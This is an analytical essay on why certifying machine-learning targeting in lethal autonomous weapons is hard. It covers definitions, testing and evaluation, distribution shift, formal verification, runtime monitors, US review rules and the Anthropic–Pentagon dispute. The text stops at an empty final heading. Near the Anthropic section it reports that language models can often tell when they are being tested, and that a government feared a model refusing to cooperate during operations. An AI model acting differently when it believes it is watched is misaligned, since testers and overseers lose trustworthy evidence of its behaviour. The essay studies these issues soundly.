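# Certifying AI in lethal autonomous weapons: is the bottleneck technology, policy or testing?

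## What is certified, and how a landmine differs from a trained targeting model

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Armed forces have owned such weapons for decades. The newer kind picks its targets using machine learning, so its targeting behaviour comes from training on examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Before a military fields one, someone with authority has to determine from evidence that it is safe, reliable and lawful enough for the job. Almost everyone who works on the problem agrees that this is hard, but they disagree about why. Some blame the technology, saying that nobody yet knows how to produce the evidence for a trained model. Others blame the rules, either because approval procedures are slow and out of date or because no binding standard exists to certify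 against. Others blame testing, which they think starts too late and has too few people.

### A definition that binds nobody

The definition above comes from the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the "standard" view and find something close to it in the positions of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), many states and most campaigners. Human Rights Watch, for instance, describes weapons that pick targets by "sensor processing rather than human input" in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The definition does not require artificial intelligence, only that the person who switches the weapon on does not choose the particular target, and may not know when or where the attack will come, as Anews explained in *Why is the world struggling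 to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). This is true of a landmine, so Lundgren and Wood list landmines as autonomous weapons under the standard view, along with missile interceptors and the anti-radiation missiles that home in on enemy radars.

They also think the view is too broad. Read literally, it includes both a combat dog and a chatbot that chooses strangers online and sends them propaganda. Their own base definition adds that the system must be "machine-based". It also includes the phrase "if properly functioning", so that a weapon that breaks down is still covered by regulation.

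In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence used a stricter definition, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". This let it say that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans for any. The ministry has since softened the wording. Lundgren and Wood object to definitions that seem meant to let a government deny having the weapons they define, and their objection seems fair.

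States have argued about autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, one of the most debated issues in September 2025 was which functions the definition should name. The chair's draft then had "select and engage", and states disagreed over whether to add "identify". By December the draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), included all three verbs. The addition could matter a good deal for mines, because a pressure plate engages whatever presses on it, which is hard to describe as identifying a target.

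The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries supported the text. As Lundgren and Wood quote it, the report describes systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and no intervention by a human operator. The ICRC (2026) had called the draft paragraph "workable and principled" and asked states not to weaken it. In an automatic United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair calls the paragraph a "working characterization" and explains that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of its intended use. He says that soldiers who pick out a particular enemy formation themselves have determined a specific group of targets. If they instead name a category,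 such as any tank in the valley, and the weapon determines which objects belong to it, the weapon stays within the characterisation.

Türkiye said for the record at the same meeting that it reads the paragraph as descriptive and the whole text as creating no new obligations. In November the treaty's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it should be binding, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A great many states can now accept the text, but there is still no agreed definition with legal force.

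### What a certificate would cover

Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that the evidence shows a system is fit for a stated use under stated conditions. Nobody can sensibly certify a drone for every use and condition. An office might find it fit to attack armoured vehicles in open desert, by day, without heavy jamming. These limits are the drone's conditions of use, and a commander could not infer from the finding that the drone is fit for a town at dusk.

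"Fit" covers several properties that people tend to confuse. Safety concerns unintended harm, such as a warhead exploding in the truck or a drone attacking its own launch crew. Reliability is the probability that the system does its intended job under stated conditions for a stated time. A pressure mine can be safe and reliable in these senses and still be unlawful for a state that has joined the treaty against anti-personnel mines, because lawfulness depends on rules outside the weapon.

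Those rules require the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to check whether using a new weapon would break them. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol. The US military services still review new weapons as a matter of policy, and Türkiye told the Geneva meeting that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

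Some of the law's demands fall on people at the moment of attack, which complicates any finding made beforehand. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, splits the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law, and determining which person or object is to be attacked. He argues that the duty applies to the actual person or object, so nobody can fully discharge it when activating a weapon that will choose its target later. The machine must then do some of the verifying. If he is right, a certifier who passes such a weapon is also vouching for its part in the verification that the law requires.

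Trust differs from the other three because it is a fact about the people who use the weapon. Soldiers can trust a bad system or distrust a good one. A military wants calibrated trust, which means that soldiers rely on the system to the degree that it is reliable in the conditions at hand. A certificate can help soldiers calibrate their trust, but it can do damage if they think it covers more than it does.

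### From requirement to fielding

The evidence comes from test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification establishes that the system meets its specification, and validation establishes that it does what its users need. A system can pass verification and fail validation if the specification was wrong. The American TEVV sequence is the best documented, and a drone that attacks armoured vehicles can serve as the example.

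A military service requires that the drone find and hit armoured vehicles at a given range, with no more than a given rate of wrong engagements. A programme office in that service turns this requirement into a specification and a contract, and agrees a test plan with the testers. The contractor then builds the drone. For the learned part, it collects and labels images, trains a model on them, and checks the model against other images kept out of the training set. That check is the first piece of verification, and the company that hopes to sell the drone carries it out.

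Next comes developmental testing, in which contractor and government engineers run the drone in simulation, then with real hardware in a laboratory, then on an instrumented range, to find faults while there is still time to fix them. Safety specialists in the service review the hazards before troops handle live weapons. Operational testing comes later and is run by a test organisation within each service that is separate from the programme office. It has ordinary soldiers use the drone against a mock enemy under realistic conditions. For larger programmes, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the operational test plan and reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress.

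Military lawyers also review the weapon during this process. For some autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 adds a review by senior officials before development begins and another before fielding. The acquisition official in charge of the programme makes the final decision on whether to buy and field the weapon. No single American office issues a document called a certificate. Instead, people with different jobs and bosses make separate findings that together serve the same purpose, and much of the argument over the bottleneck is about which of these findings is the weak one.

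Other states arrange the steps differently, and few publish much about them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute places most of these steps in procurement, when states specify how people and the machine will interact, conduct legal reviews and carry out assurance. This comes from its note for a March 2026 briefing in Geneva, posted by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

### Four weapons, three questions

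How much certification can achieve depends on what triggers the weapon, whether engineers can list its behaviour in advance, and whether the weapon can change after approval.

| Weapon | What triggers it | Can engineers list its behaviour in advance? | Can it change after approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine | A force on the plate above a set value | Yes | No, apart from ageing |
| Rule-based air-defence gun, such as Phalanx | A radar track that meets written criteria | The rules, yes; everything the radar will meet, no | Only if somebody edits the software or settings |
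| Drone with a frozen image classifier | A score, computed from a camera image, above a set value | No; they can only sample it | Only if somebody installs a new model |
| Drone with in-service learning | The same kind of score, from parameters that keep shifting | No, and old samples go stale | Yes, with nobody touching it |

In a typical pressure mine, a plate rests on a spring. When the load on the plate is heavy enough, the spring gives way and drives a firing pin into a detonator, which sets off the main charge. If *F* is the force on the plate and *F*₀ is the force at which the spring yields, the mine fires when *F* ≥ *F*₀. An engineer can measure *F*₀ by putting the mine under a press and raising the load until the fuze fires, then repeat the test on a batch of mines in hot, cold and wet conditions. *F*₀ will differ a little from one mine to the next and drift as the metal corrodes,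 but there is almost nothing else to know about the trigger. Designers of anti-tank mines set *F*₀ high enough that a person on foot will not normally fire one, but a loaded school bus will.

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles. Its logic has more parts than a mine's, but people wrote all of them. In Iron Dome, Israel's rocket-defence system, radar finds an object and software uses its direction and speed to determine whether it is a viable target, according to the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026). Phalanx applies similar criteria to each radar track. Engineers can read every rule and test it with cases just inside and just outside each limit. They cannot list every object that will cross the radar beam, so the gun can still surprise its crew, but when it fires wrongly, investigators can find the rule that allowed it. The crew can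 switch the gun off, though *Warfare* notes that a person's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine".

Like the mine, a frozen image classifier has a threshold. The model computes a score *s*(*x*) from the camera image *x*, and the drone treats the object as a tank when *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*. But while anyone with a gauge can measure the force on a mine's plate, the score comes from arithmetic on what may be millions of parameters, which a training procedure adjusted until the scores were right on labelled examples. The program contains no explicit description of a tank. The model might be responding to the gun barrel, to churned mud, or to the sort of ground on which the tanks in the training pictures happened to stand, and its results on similar test pictures could look equally good in each case.

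Testers also cannot try every possible input. A small colour image, 224 pixels by 224 with three colour values per pixel, contains 150,528 values. Each value has 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images is 256 to the power 150,528, which is more than 362,000 digits long. Nearly all of these images are static that no camera would record, but those a camera could record are still far too many to test. Testers therefore use a sample, which is informative to the extent that it resembles the place where the army will use the drone. When the conditions of use differ from those of training and testing, which engineers call distribution shift, good test scores are a poor guide to how the drone will perform.

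A frozen model doesn't change after training, so it computes the same score for the same image on the last day of a war as on the first. Talk of weapons that "learn" tends to obscure this. As far as public information shows, most machine learning models in fielded weapons are trained before deployment and then frozen.

Lundgren and Wood give a reason to expect it to stay that way. They write that a system that can alter its own program in real time "almost certainly" could not undergo the TEVV that a weapon needs before a military may field it. They also call it illegal to deploy a system that can change its internal states and perhaps its programming by itself. They argue that a state could not assure itself under Article 36 that the weapon's use would be lawful, and that an unpredictable weapon may be one that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, which Article 51 of the same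 protocol forbids. This argument is too broad, because any computer that follows a radar track changes its internal states, and a drone that learned in service only how to save battery would threaten no one. But the difficulty is real for a model that keeps adjusting what it counts as a target, because soldiers would be using different parameters from the ones the testers examined.

### The school bus and the tank

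People who want more autonomy in weapons also like to cite the landmine. Palmer Luckey founded Anduril Industries, an American company that makes autonomous drones, submarines and aircraft. He told *60 Minutes* that there was "no moral high ground" in building a mine that will blow up a bus carrying schoolchildren as readily as a Russian tank. He said the choice was "between smart weapons and dumb weapons", not between smart weapons and none (CBS News, *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military*). He had made the same argument in a TED talk that April (Defence Connect, *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey*). In the talk he also said that ships' close-in guns, the Aegis air-defence system and anti-radiation missiles had been attacking targets on their own for decades, and that people should judge such weapons "problem by problem".

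He is right about the history, and the argument about mines has a sound core, which a little probability brings out. Suppose engineers keep the pressure fuze and add a classifier that can only block it. The mine now kills the children only if the bus drives over it *and* the classifier takes the bus for armour:

P(mine fires on bus) = P(bus presses plate) × P(classifier errs, given that the bus presses plate)

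The last factor cannot be greater than one, so this mine hits no more buses than the old one would have hit in the same spot, however poor its classifier is. A certifier can certify that limit without understanding the classifier. The guarantee lapses if the army changes where it lays its mines. Officers with uncalibrated trust in the classifier may believe that their mines spare buses and start to lay them on roads that buses use.

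Most of the weapons in this debate, however, are not mines with an added veto. A drone that hunts armoured vehicles has no pressure plate, so the classifier's score triggers the attack. The drone also travels to its targets, and no older, simpler device limits its mistakes.

The reply to Luckey is that a mine, though indiscriminate, has a fully known mechanism. It will fire on the bus every time, so an army can mark the field, fence it and keep it away from the school route, though many armies have not. A classifier can discriminate between targets, but its failures are hard to foresee. It may pass over thousands of buses and then pick out one with luggage on the roof and a low sun behind it, because no tester thought of that combination. Peter Asaro, who teaches the ethics of technology at The New School and speaks for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, made this point about Anduril's products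 in remarks to CNN Business that Stanford CIS reproduces in *Palmer Luckey's second act*. He asked what the error rates for misidentification were, and answered, "You don't really know unless you can test the system."

Luckey also says that every Anduril weapon has a "kill switch" that lets a person intervene. This supports his case, since mines generally have nothing similar. But in his TED talk he argued for autonomy partly because an enemy can defeat remotely piloted weapons by breaking the remote link, and that would also disable a kill switch that works by radio.

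The reply does not really answer his point about harm. If the classifier mistakes one bus in ten thousand for a tank, it would kill far fewer children than a mine on the same road, and it would be odd to prefer the mine because its killings are easier to predict. But a hydraulic press and a few days are enough to show what the mine will do to the bus, whereas somebody has to show, before the drone flies, that the classifier's error rate is one in ten thousand in the country and season in which the army means to fight.

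## The view that the technology cannot yet supply the evidence

Some people think nobody can yet produce that kind of evidence for a trained model, however much time and money testers have. Much of their case comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) was written for the Pentagon's developmental test office. It says that an autonomous system's inputs, memory, missions and possible actions combine in too many ways for anyone to test "even a representative sample".

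They were worried about systems that take in many kinds of data, build an internal picture of their surroundings, and choose an action through steps that no engineer can follow line by line. Ordinary testing works well for simpler automatic decisions, such as an anti-lock brake comparing a sensor reading with a threshold. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018), a companion IDA paper, lists ten testing problems that autonomy creates or makes worse. Researchers writing in 2025 and 2026 still describe many of the problems raised in these two papers.

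### Nobody can write down "lawful target"

Verification requires a written specification to check the system against. For a pressure mine, this can be a pressure threshold. For a drone that may attack only lawful targets, the natural starting point is Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, which defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A camera cannot detect an object's purpose or the military advantage of destroying it.

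Suppose a farm lorry carries grain on Monday and artillery shells on Tuesday, under the same tarpaulin. If a drone's camera records the same image on both days, its model computes the same score. Whatever threshold the engineers choose, the drone will be wrong about the lorry on one of the two days. More training data would not help, because the image does not contain the information that separates the two cases.

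Engineers can specify something narrower that a camera can see, such as certain types of tank, and leave the remaining judgement to the commander who decides where to send the drone. This works well where nearly every tank is a lawful target. But a tank whose crew is trying to surrender still looks like a tank, and so does one on display outside a museum. Armies never needed to tell gunners not to fire at museum displays. Haugh and colleagues observe that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete because their writers reason by analogy with people. Sparrow and colleagues add that testers will have to look explicitly for failures that armies used to avoid through training and common sense.

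With machine learning, the people who label the training pictures do some of the work of specifying targets. They must decide, for example, whether a blurred pickup with a pipe in the back counts as a military vehicle, and each decision adds a little to the specification. A certifier who wants to know what the drone will treat as a target therefore has to examine the labels as well as the contract.

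### Too many situations, and no known way to sample them

There are too many possible camera images to test, and most are random noise, so a tester might list battlefield conditions instead. Ten conditions, such as season, light, dust, range and type of ground, with five levels each, give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Testing each combination once, at one trial a minute, day and night, would take more than eighteen years and would still miss any condition nobody had thought to list.

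Engineers don't test ordinary products exhaustively either. They test a sample and draw conclusions about the rest, which works when they know roughly what the rest consists of. Similarly, a pollster can question two thousand people to learn about a country of sixty million, but only with some idea of who lives there. Sparrow and colleagues argue that sampling fails for autonomous weapons because nobody knows how often a system will meet each kind of situation, even without an enemy. This objection is stronger and more important than the objection that there are too many cases to test.

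Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* gives a hypothetical example of what can go wrong. An operator hears that her machine is 90% accurate, but it could be failing every time visibility is poor. If 90% of the trials took place in clear weather, the arithmetic would be:

overall accuracy = (0.9 × 100%) + (0.1 × 0%) = 90%

The same machine's accuracy would fall to 50% on a coast where fog covers half the days, even though nobody had altered it. Testers can account for fog by reporting results separately for each kind of weather. But a trained model may also depend on a condition that testers never recorded, and they cannot report separate results for it.

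Copies of the same model also tend to fail together. Unlike conscripts, who will misread a scene in different ways, drones with the same parameters will make the same mistake when they see the same thing. Sparrow and colleagues warn that such failures could happen across a whole force at once. This also weakens test results, because testers learn little more about the classifier by flying fifty identical drones past one bus than by flying one drone past it fifty times.

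### A new country, or a clever enemy

Distribution shift is the version of this problem that AI researchers know best. Engineers train and test the model under one set of conditions, but the army cares about its error in war, where conditions may differ. A low error in testing is evidence about the error in war only if the two sets of conditions are alike in the features that the model uses, and usually nobody knows which features those are.

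*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. This could happen if nearly every hard, straight edge in the forest pictures belonged to a vehicle. The model may then have learned to look for hard edges, which the shadows of desert rocks also have.

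They also describe a less obvious failure, in which a developer trains a model on pictures from many climates but runs field trials only in temperate Europe, adjusting the model until the European results are good. These adjustments can fit the model so closely to European conditions that it gets worse in the tropics, even though its training data included the tropics. Because the trials take place only in Europe, nobody will notice the problem until the army uses the model in the tropics.

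This position paper argues for regulation, and its forest and desert example is hypothetical, but the general effect is well established in civilian AI. A certificate can reduce the risk by restricting the conditions of use, as with the drone approved only for open desert by day, but whoever writes the restrictions has to know which conditions matter.

Unlike bad weather, an enemy can deliberately try to fool a classifier. The classifier's score depends on many thousands of pixel values, so many changes, each too small for a person to notice, can add up to move the score past the threshold. Training makes the score right on the training examples but constrains it much less on other inputs. Haugh and colleagues note that an enemy can interfere with a learned system during its training as well as in use. Their example, which doesn't involve targeting, is an uncrewed aircraft that keeps swerving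 because someone has created the illusion of nearby objects.

An error rate is an average over situations as they ordinarily occur. If a drone mistakes one bus in ten thousand for a tank, and an enemy can work out which features of the bus caused the mistake, the enemy can reproduce it deliberately. The certifier then needs evidence about the worst case, which an average does not provide.

### Right answers for unknown reasons

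Unlike Phalanx, a trained model contains no written rule that investigators could trace after a mistake. Haugh and colleagues write that the way it turns inputs into outputs looks "much more like an intuition or hunch than like reasoning".

They list four uses for an explanation: diagnosing faults, predicting behaviour, finding the limits within which the system performs reliably, and helping people to trust it appropriately. A certifier most needs to predict behaviour and find those limits. If engineers knew that the model recognised tanks by their gun barrels, they would test it on tanks with the barrel hidden and spend less effort testing it on different soil colours. Without that knowledge, they would have to treat every untested condition as a possible cause of failure.

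Even a successful trial may mislead. In another of Brookings' hypothetical cases, a vision system confuses two buildings and picks the wrong one for an air strike, but that building also happens to contain enemy fighters. The mission succeeds, so the error may never be discovered.

The IDA researchers wanted engineers to measure what happens inside the software, much as they put temperature and pressure sensors inside an engine. They admitted that raw measurements are far from an explanation. Engineers would have to turn a list of the weights in one layer of a network into a statement such as "the system seems to be recognizing cats by their ears and coloration". Even if a system reports its own reasons, somebody has to check that the reports are true.

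This problem has persisted since 2018, at least for the largest models. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) states that developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models) cannot interpret the models' internal workings. Evaluators therefore mostly choose inputs and watch what the model does.

### What a proof can establish

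Formal verification can avoid sampling because a mathematical proof covers every case in its scope. Haugh and colleagues give the example of a weapon that cannot fire while its turret is rotating. Firing and rotation each correspond to something specific in the software, so engineers can state the property exactly and try to prove it.

For an image classifier, the property that researchers most often try to prove is called local robustness. Take one particular image *x* and let *f*(*x*) be the class that the network gives it:

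for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ ≤ ε, *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*)

The expression ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ is the largest change in any single pixel value. The formula therefore means that the network gives the same class to every image in which no pixel value differs from that in *x* by more than ε. Even if ε is a single brightness level, each of the 150,528 values in a small colour image can usually go up, go down or stay the same, which makes about 3 to the power 150,528 images. A proof can cover all of these images, which are too many to test individually.

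The proof takes a lot of computation because many networks consist largely of units called ReLUs, which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. The arithmetic is simple on either side of zero, but the prover often cannot determine in advance which side a unit's input will be on.

A tiny network shows the problem. Two units compute *a* = max(0, *v*) and *b* = max(0, −*v*), where *v* is between −1 and 1, and the network attacks if *a* + *b* exceeds 1.5. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two maximums gives an upper bound of 2, which is too high to rule out an attack. But the sum never exceeds 1, because at least one unit always outputs 0. The prover can show this by handling the cases *v* ≥ 0 and *v* ≤ 0 separately.

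With *n* units that could be on either side of zero, there may be as many as 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Real tools do far better than the worst case, mainly because a small ε keeps most units on one side of zero for every input considered, so those units don't need to be split into two cases.

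Researchers compare their tools each year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which held its sixth round in 2025. One of the smaller test problems is a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 ReLUs each, for which tools can prove properties over wide ranges of inputs. One of the larger ones, added in 2022, is VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. It takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, and the properties to be proved range from changes to one pixel up to very small changes to all of them. Haugh and colleagues reported "fairly tight bounds" on the size of problem that formal methods could handle. Those bounds have clearly moved, but a proof about a network as large as VGG-16 covers only slight variations of one image.

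Even with larger networks and faster provers, a robustness proof would not show that a target is lawful. If the network classifies a school bus as a tank in image *x*, the proof would establish that it does the same in every image within ε of *x*. Turning the bus by thirty degrees changes many pixels by much more than ε, so the proof does not cover the turned bus. To prove that the network attacks only tanks, somebody would have to write a formula in pixel values that is true of all pictures of tanks and false of everything else. That formula could itself identify tanks, so there would hardly be any need to train a network. A formula for lawfulness is even further off, because a lorry carrying grain can produce the same pixels as one carrying shells.

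### Guarding a boundary and guarding a target

In runtime assurance, engineers assume that nobody can verify the complex controller, so they surround it with three simpler parts that they can verify. A monitor detects when the system is about to break a set limit, a switch takes control away from the complex controller, and a fallback performs a simple, safe action.

Suppose a drone must stay inside a box on the map. It is flying towards the edge at speed *v*, it can slow down at rate *a*, and switching from the learned software to the fallback takes time τ. It needs a distance of *v*τ + *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 30 metres a second, with a half-second delay and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, this is 15 + 90 = 105 metres. The monitor compares this distance with the distance left and switches in time for the fallback to turn the drone around. As long as the position sensor and the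 brakes work, the drone stays in the box whatever the learned software commands.

A minimum altitude works in the same way, and engineers have flown machine-learning pilots in real jets within limits of this kind. They can measure the altitude, they know the limit, and they can use physics to calculate how much warning they need.

Target identification provides none of this. The monitor would have to measure whether the object ahead is a lawful target, and if a simple, verified device could do that, the designers would use it instead of the classifier. A second classifier could serve as the monitor, but it would need its own evidence, and if it learned from similar pictures it might well misidentify the same bus. There is also no stopping distance, because the drone does not drift gradually towards a misidentification in a way that a sensor could track. Once the score passes the threshold,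 the drone can fly at the bus with its steering and fuze working perfectly.

Holding fire is a fallback until the weapon is released. This is safe for the people in the bus, but it may not be safe for a ship's crew with a missile coming at them.

Runtime assurance can still limit what the classifier can do. A monitor can confine attacks to a set area and time, cap their number, and check a few crude physical facts. If length is measured reliably, a rule that blocks attacks on anything shorter than five metres would protect people on foot even from a very poor classifier, though it would not protect the bus, which is longer than that. Like the pressure plate on Luckey's improved mine, such a rule limits harm without anyone having to understand the model.

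Richard and colleagues reach a similar view of a different kind of system: AI agents in command and control, which pursue goals over many steps, use tools and keep a memory. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices for their suitability to these agents and concluded that the record does not support broad claims about how such a system will behave. Narrower claims, such as that an agent stays within a bounded mission or obeys software-enforced limits, could become supportable once the methods mature. Their review leaves out older kinds of machine learning, so it applies to a drone's frozen classifier only by analogy.

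### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude family of language models, claimed that the technology it sells is not ready. According to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the US military was already using Claude widely for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic asked for two exceptions, which *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) describes as fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

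Anthropic objected to mass surveillance as a violation of rights, but its objection to fully autonomous weapons was about reliability. Amodei, the company's chief executive, allowed that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said that frontier systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that, without proper oversight, these weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement that professional troops show every day, as Fortune (2026) reported.

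The Pentagon's response mostly addressed who should decide how the technology is used, rather than whether it is reliable. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", as quoted in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026). He also denied that the Pentagon wanted to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, had argued earlier that the government's existing safeguards should be enough, Breaking Defense reported. The government may well be right about who decides, since an elected government has a much better claim than a supplier to settle how its army fights. But this authority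 does not make a model reliable, and a lawful use can still go badly.

Amodei's statement is also weaker evidence than people who agree with him sometimes assume. It is a supplier's judgement about the kind of product it sells, and it concerns large general-purpose models. A drone that looks for tanks can run on a small image classifier trained only for that job, so someone could accept everything Amodei wrote and still think the classifier is ready.

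In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company sued over both designations. In August a federal court in California ruled that one of them was invalid under its statute and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

But in the latest ruling, on 25 September 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges asked only whether the Secretary's finding of risk was reasonable. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer questions from researchers at an agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The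 government feared loss of life if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this fear reasonable and held that the law did not require malice by the company, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse thought the court would probably grant it (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

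Both sides in the case argued that soldiers could not fully rely on Claude, although the case did not depend on whether it could safely run a weapon. Anthropic feared that the model would attack the wrong people, while the government feared that it would refuse an order.

Language models pose a testing problem that a simple image classifier does not, because they can sometimes tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave leading models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.92 for people. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model sometimes said it thought it was being tested. Testers normally assume that a system will behave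 the same in use as it did in testing. Neither result shows that a model would behave well on the range and badly in a war, but testers now need evidence for that assumption when they test these models.

### Older weapons were never fully verified either

The best objection to this view is that it sets too high a standard of evidence. No army has fired a shell in every combination of heat, damp, age and rough handling, yet armies use shells anyway, as the IDA researchers acknowledge. Sparrow and colleagues point out that armed forces field systems containing explosives after analysis puts the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million, or even one in ten million. Nobody could run enough trials to confirm probabilities that small. Requiring exhaustive testing would therefore rule out conventional weapons such as howitzers as well as drones.

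If certification required listing everything a weapon might do, or reading its reasons from its internal workings, human soldiers would fail too. Nobody can do either for a nineteen-year-old with a rifle, but armies deploy soldiers that age after a few months of training.

This objection succeeds against a demand for complete verification, but less so against a demand for some good argument that extends the results of tests people can run to situations they cannot test. Engineers have such an argument for a shell. Suppose its fuze has two safety locks, one that opens only under the shock of firing and one that opens only when the shell spins. If each lock fails once in a thousand times, which a factory can check, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times (1,000 × 1,000). The physics of shock and spin gives the engineers a reason to believe the failures are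 independent, though they still have to check for a common cause such as corrosion.

Nobody knows how to break a classifier's error rate into parts like these. Richard and colleagues make a related point about AI agents, where they think the main weakness is the argument that connects test results to behaviour in the field. Comparing classifiers with soldiers is harder, because the evidence about soldiers is not very good either. Still, armies have long experience of how people fail, soldiers do not all fail in the same way at the same moment, and a sergeant can tell them in one sentence about the tank outside the museum.

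The IDA researchers proposed combining every available kind of evidence into a case for dependability, as engineers do for explosives. That looks achievable for the drone over open desert by day, where few things resemble a tank, the army can photograph the ground in advance, and a monitor can keep the drone inside the area. Over a town full of buses, wrecks and covered lorries, the engineers would again have to estimate an error rate from a sample without knowing what the sample should contain.

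## The view that approval rules are slow, misread or out of date

Even if the engineers have done all they can for the drone that attacks armoured vehicles in open desert, somebody still has to approve it, and some people think usable weapons get stuck at this stage. Some say officials misread American policy and give up on weapons it would allow, while others say the policy has fallen behind the weapons. The most practical complaint is that ordinary paperwork, such as safety reviews, legal reviews and permission to use radio frequencies, can take months even when nobody doubts the system.

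### Which weapons need the extra reviews

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart and a working group of officials, but set no major new limits on what the military may develop.

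The directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or mines.

Every weapon the directive covers must go through developmental and operational testing, but only some autonomous weapons also need the two senior reviews. The development review falls between early prototyping and formal development, and needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. At the fielding review, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

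A weapon needs neither review if it falls into one of these groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against fast or massed attacks, and that fire at equipment and not at people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels by firing at equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a microwave device that stalls engines.

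Phalanx is exempt because it defends a crewed ship. The desert drone is not exempt if its operators send it to attack any armoured vehicle it finds. If it can attack only a particular formation of tanks that an operator has selected, it counts as semi-autonomous and needs neither review, even if it finds those tanks using the same classifier, with the same error rate. Whether senior officials review the drone depends on who chooses the group of targets, and hardly at all on how well anyone understands the model.

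Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a borderline case. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that its aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to hide. If the drones then search for them one at a time, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the operator selected. If the programme office says they are, it must record its reasons but avoids both reviews.

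### What the reviewers check

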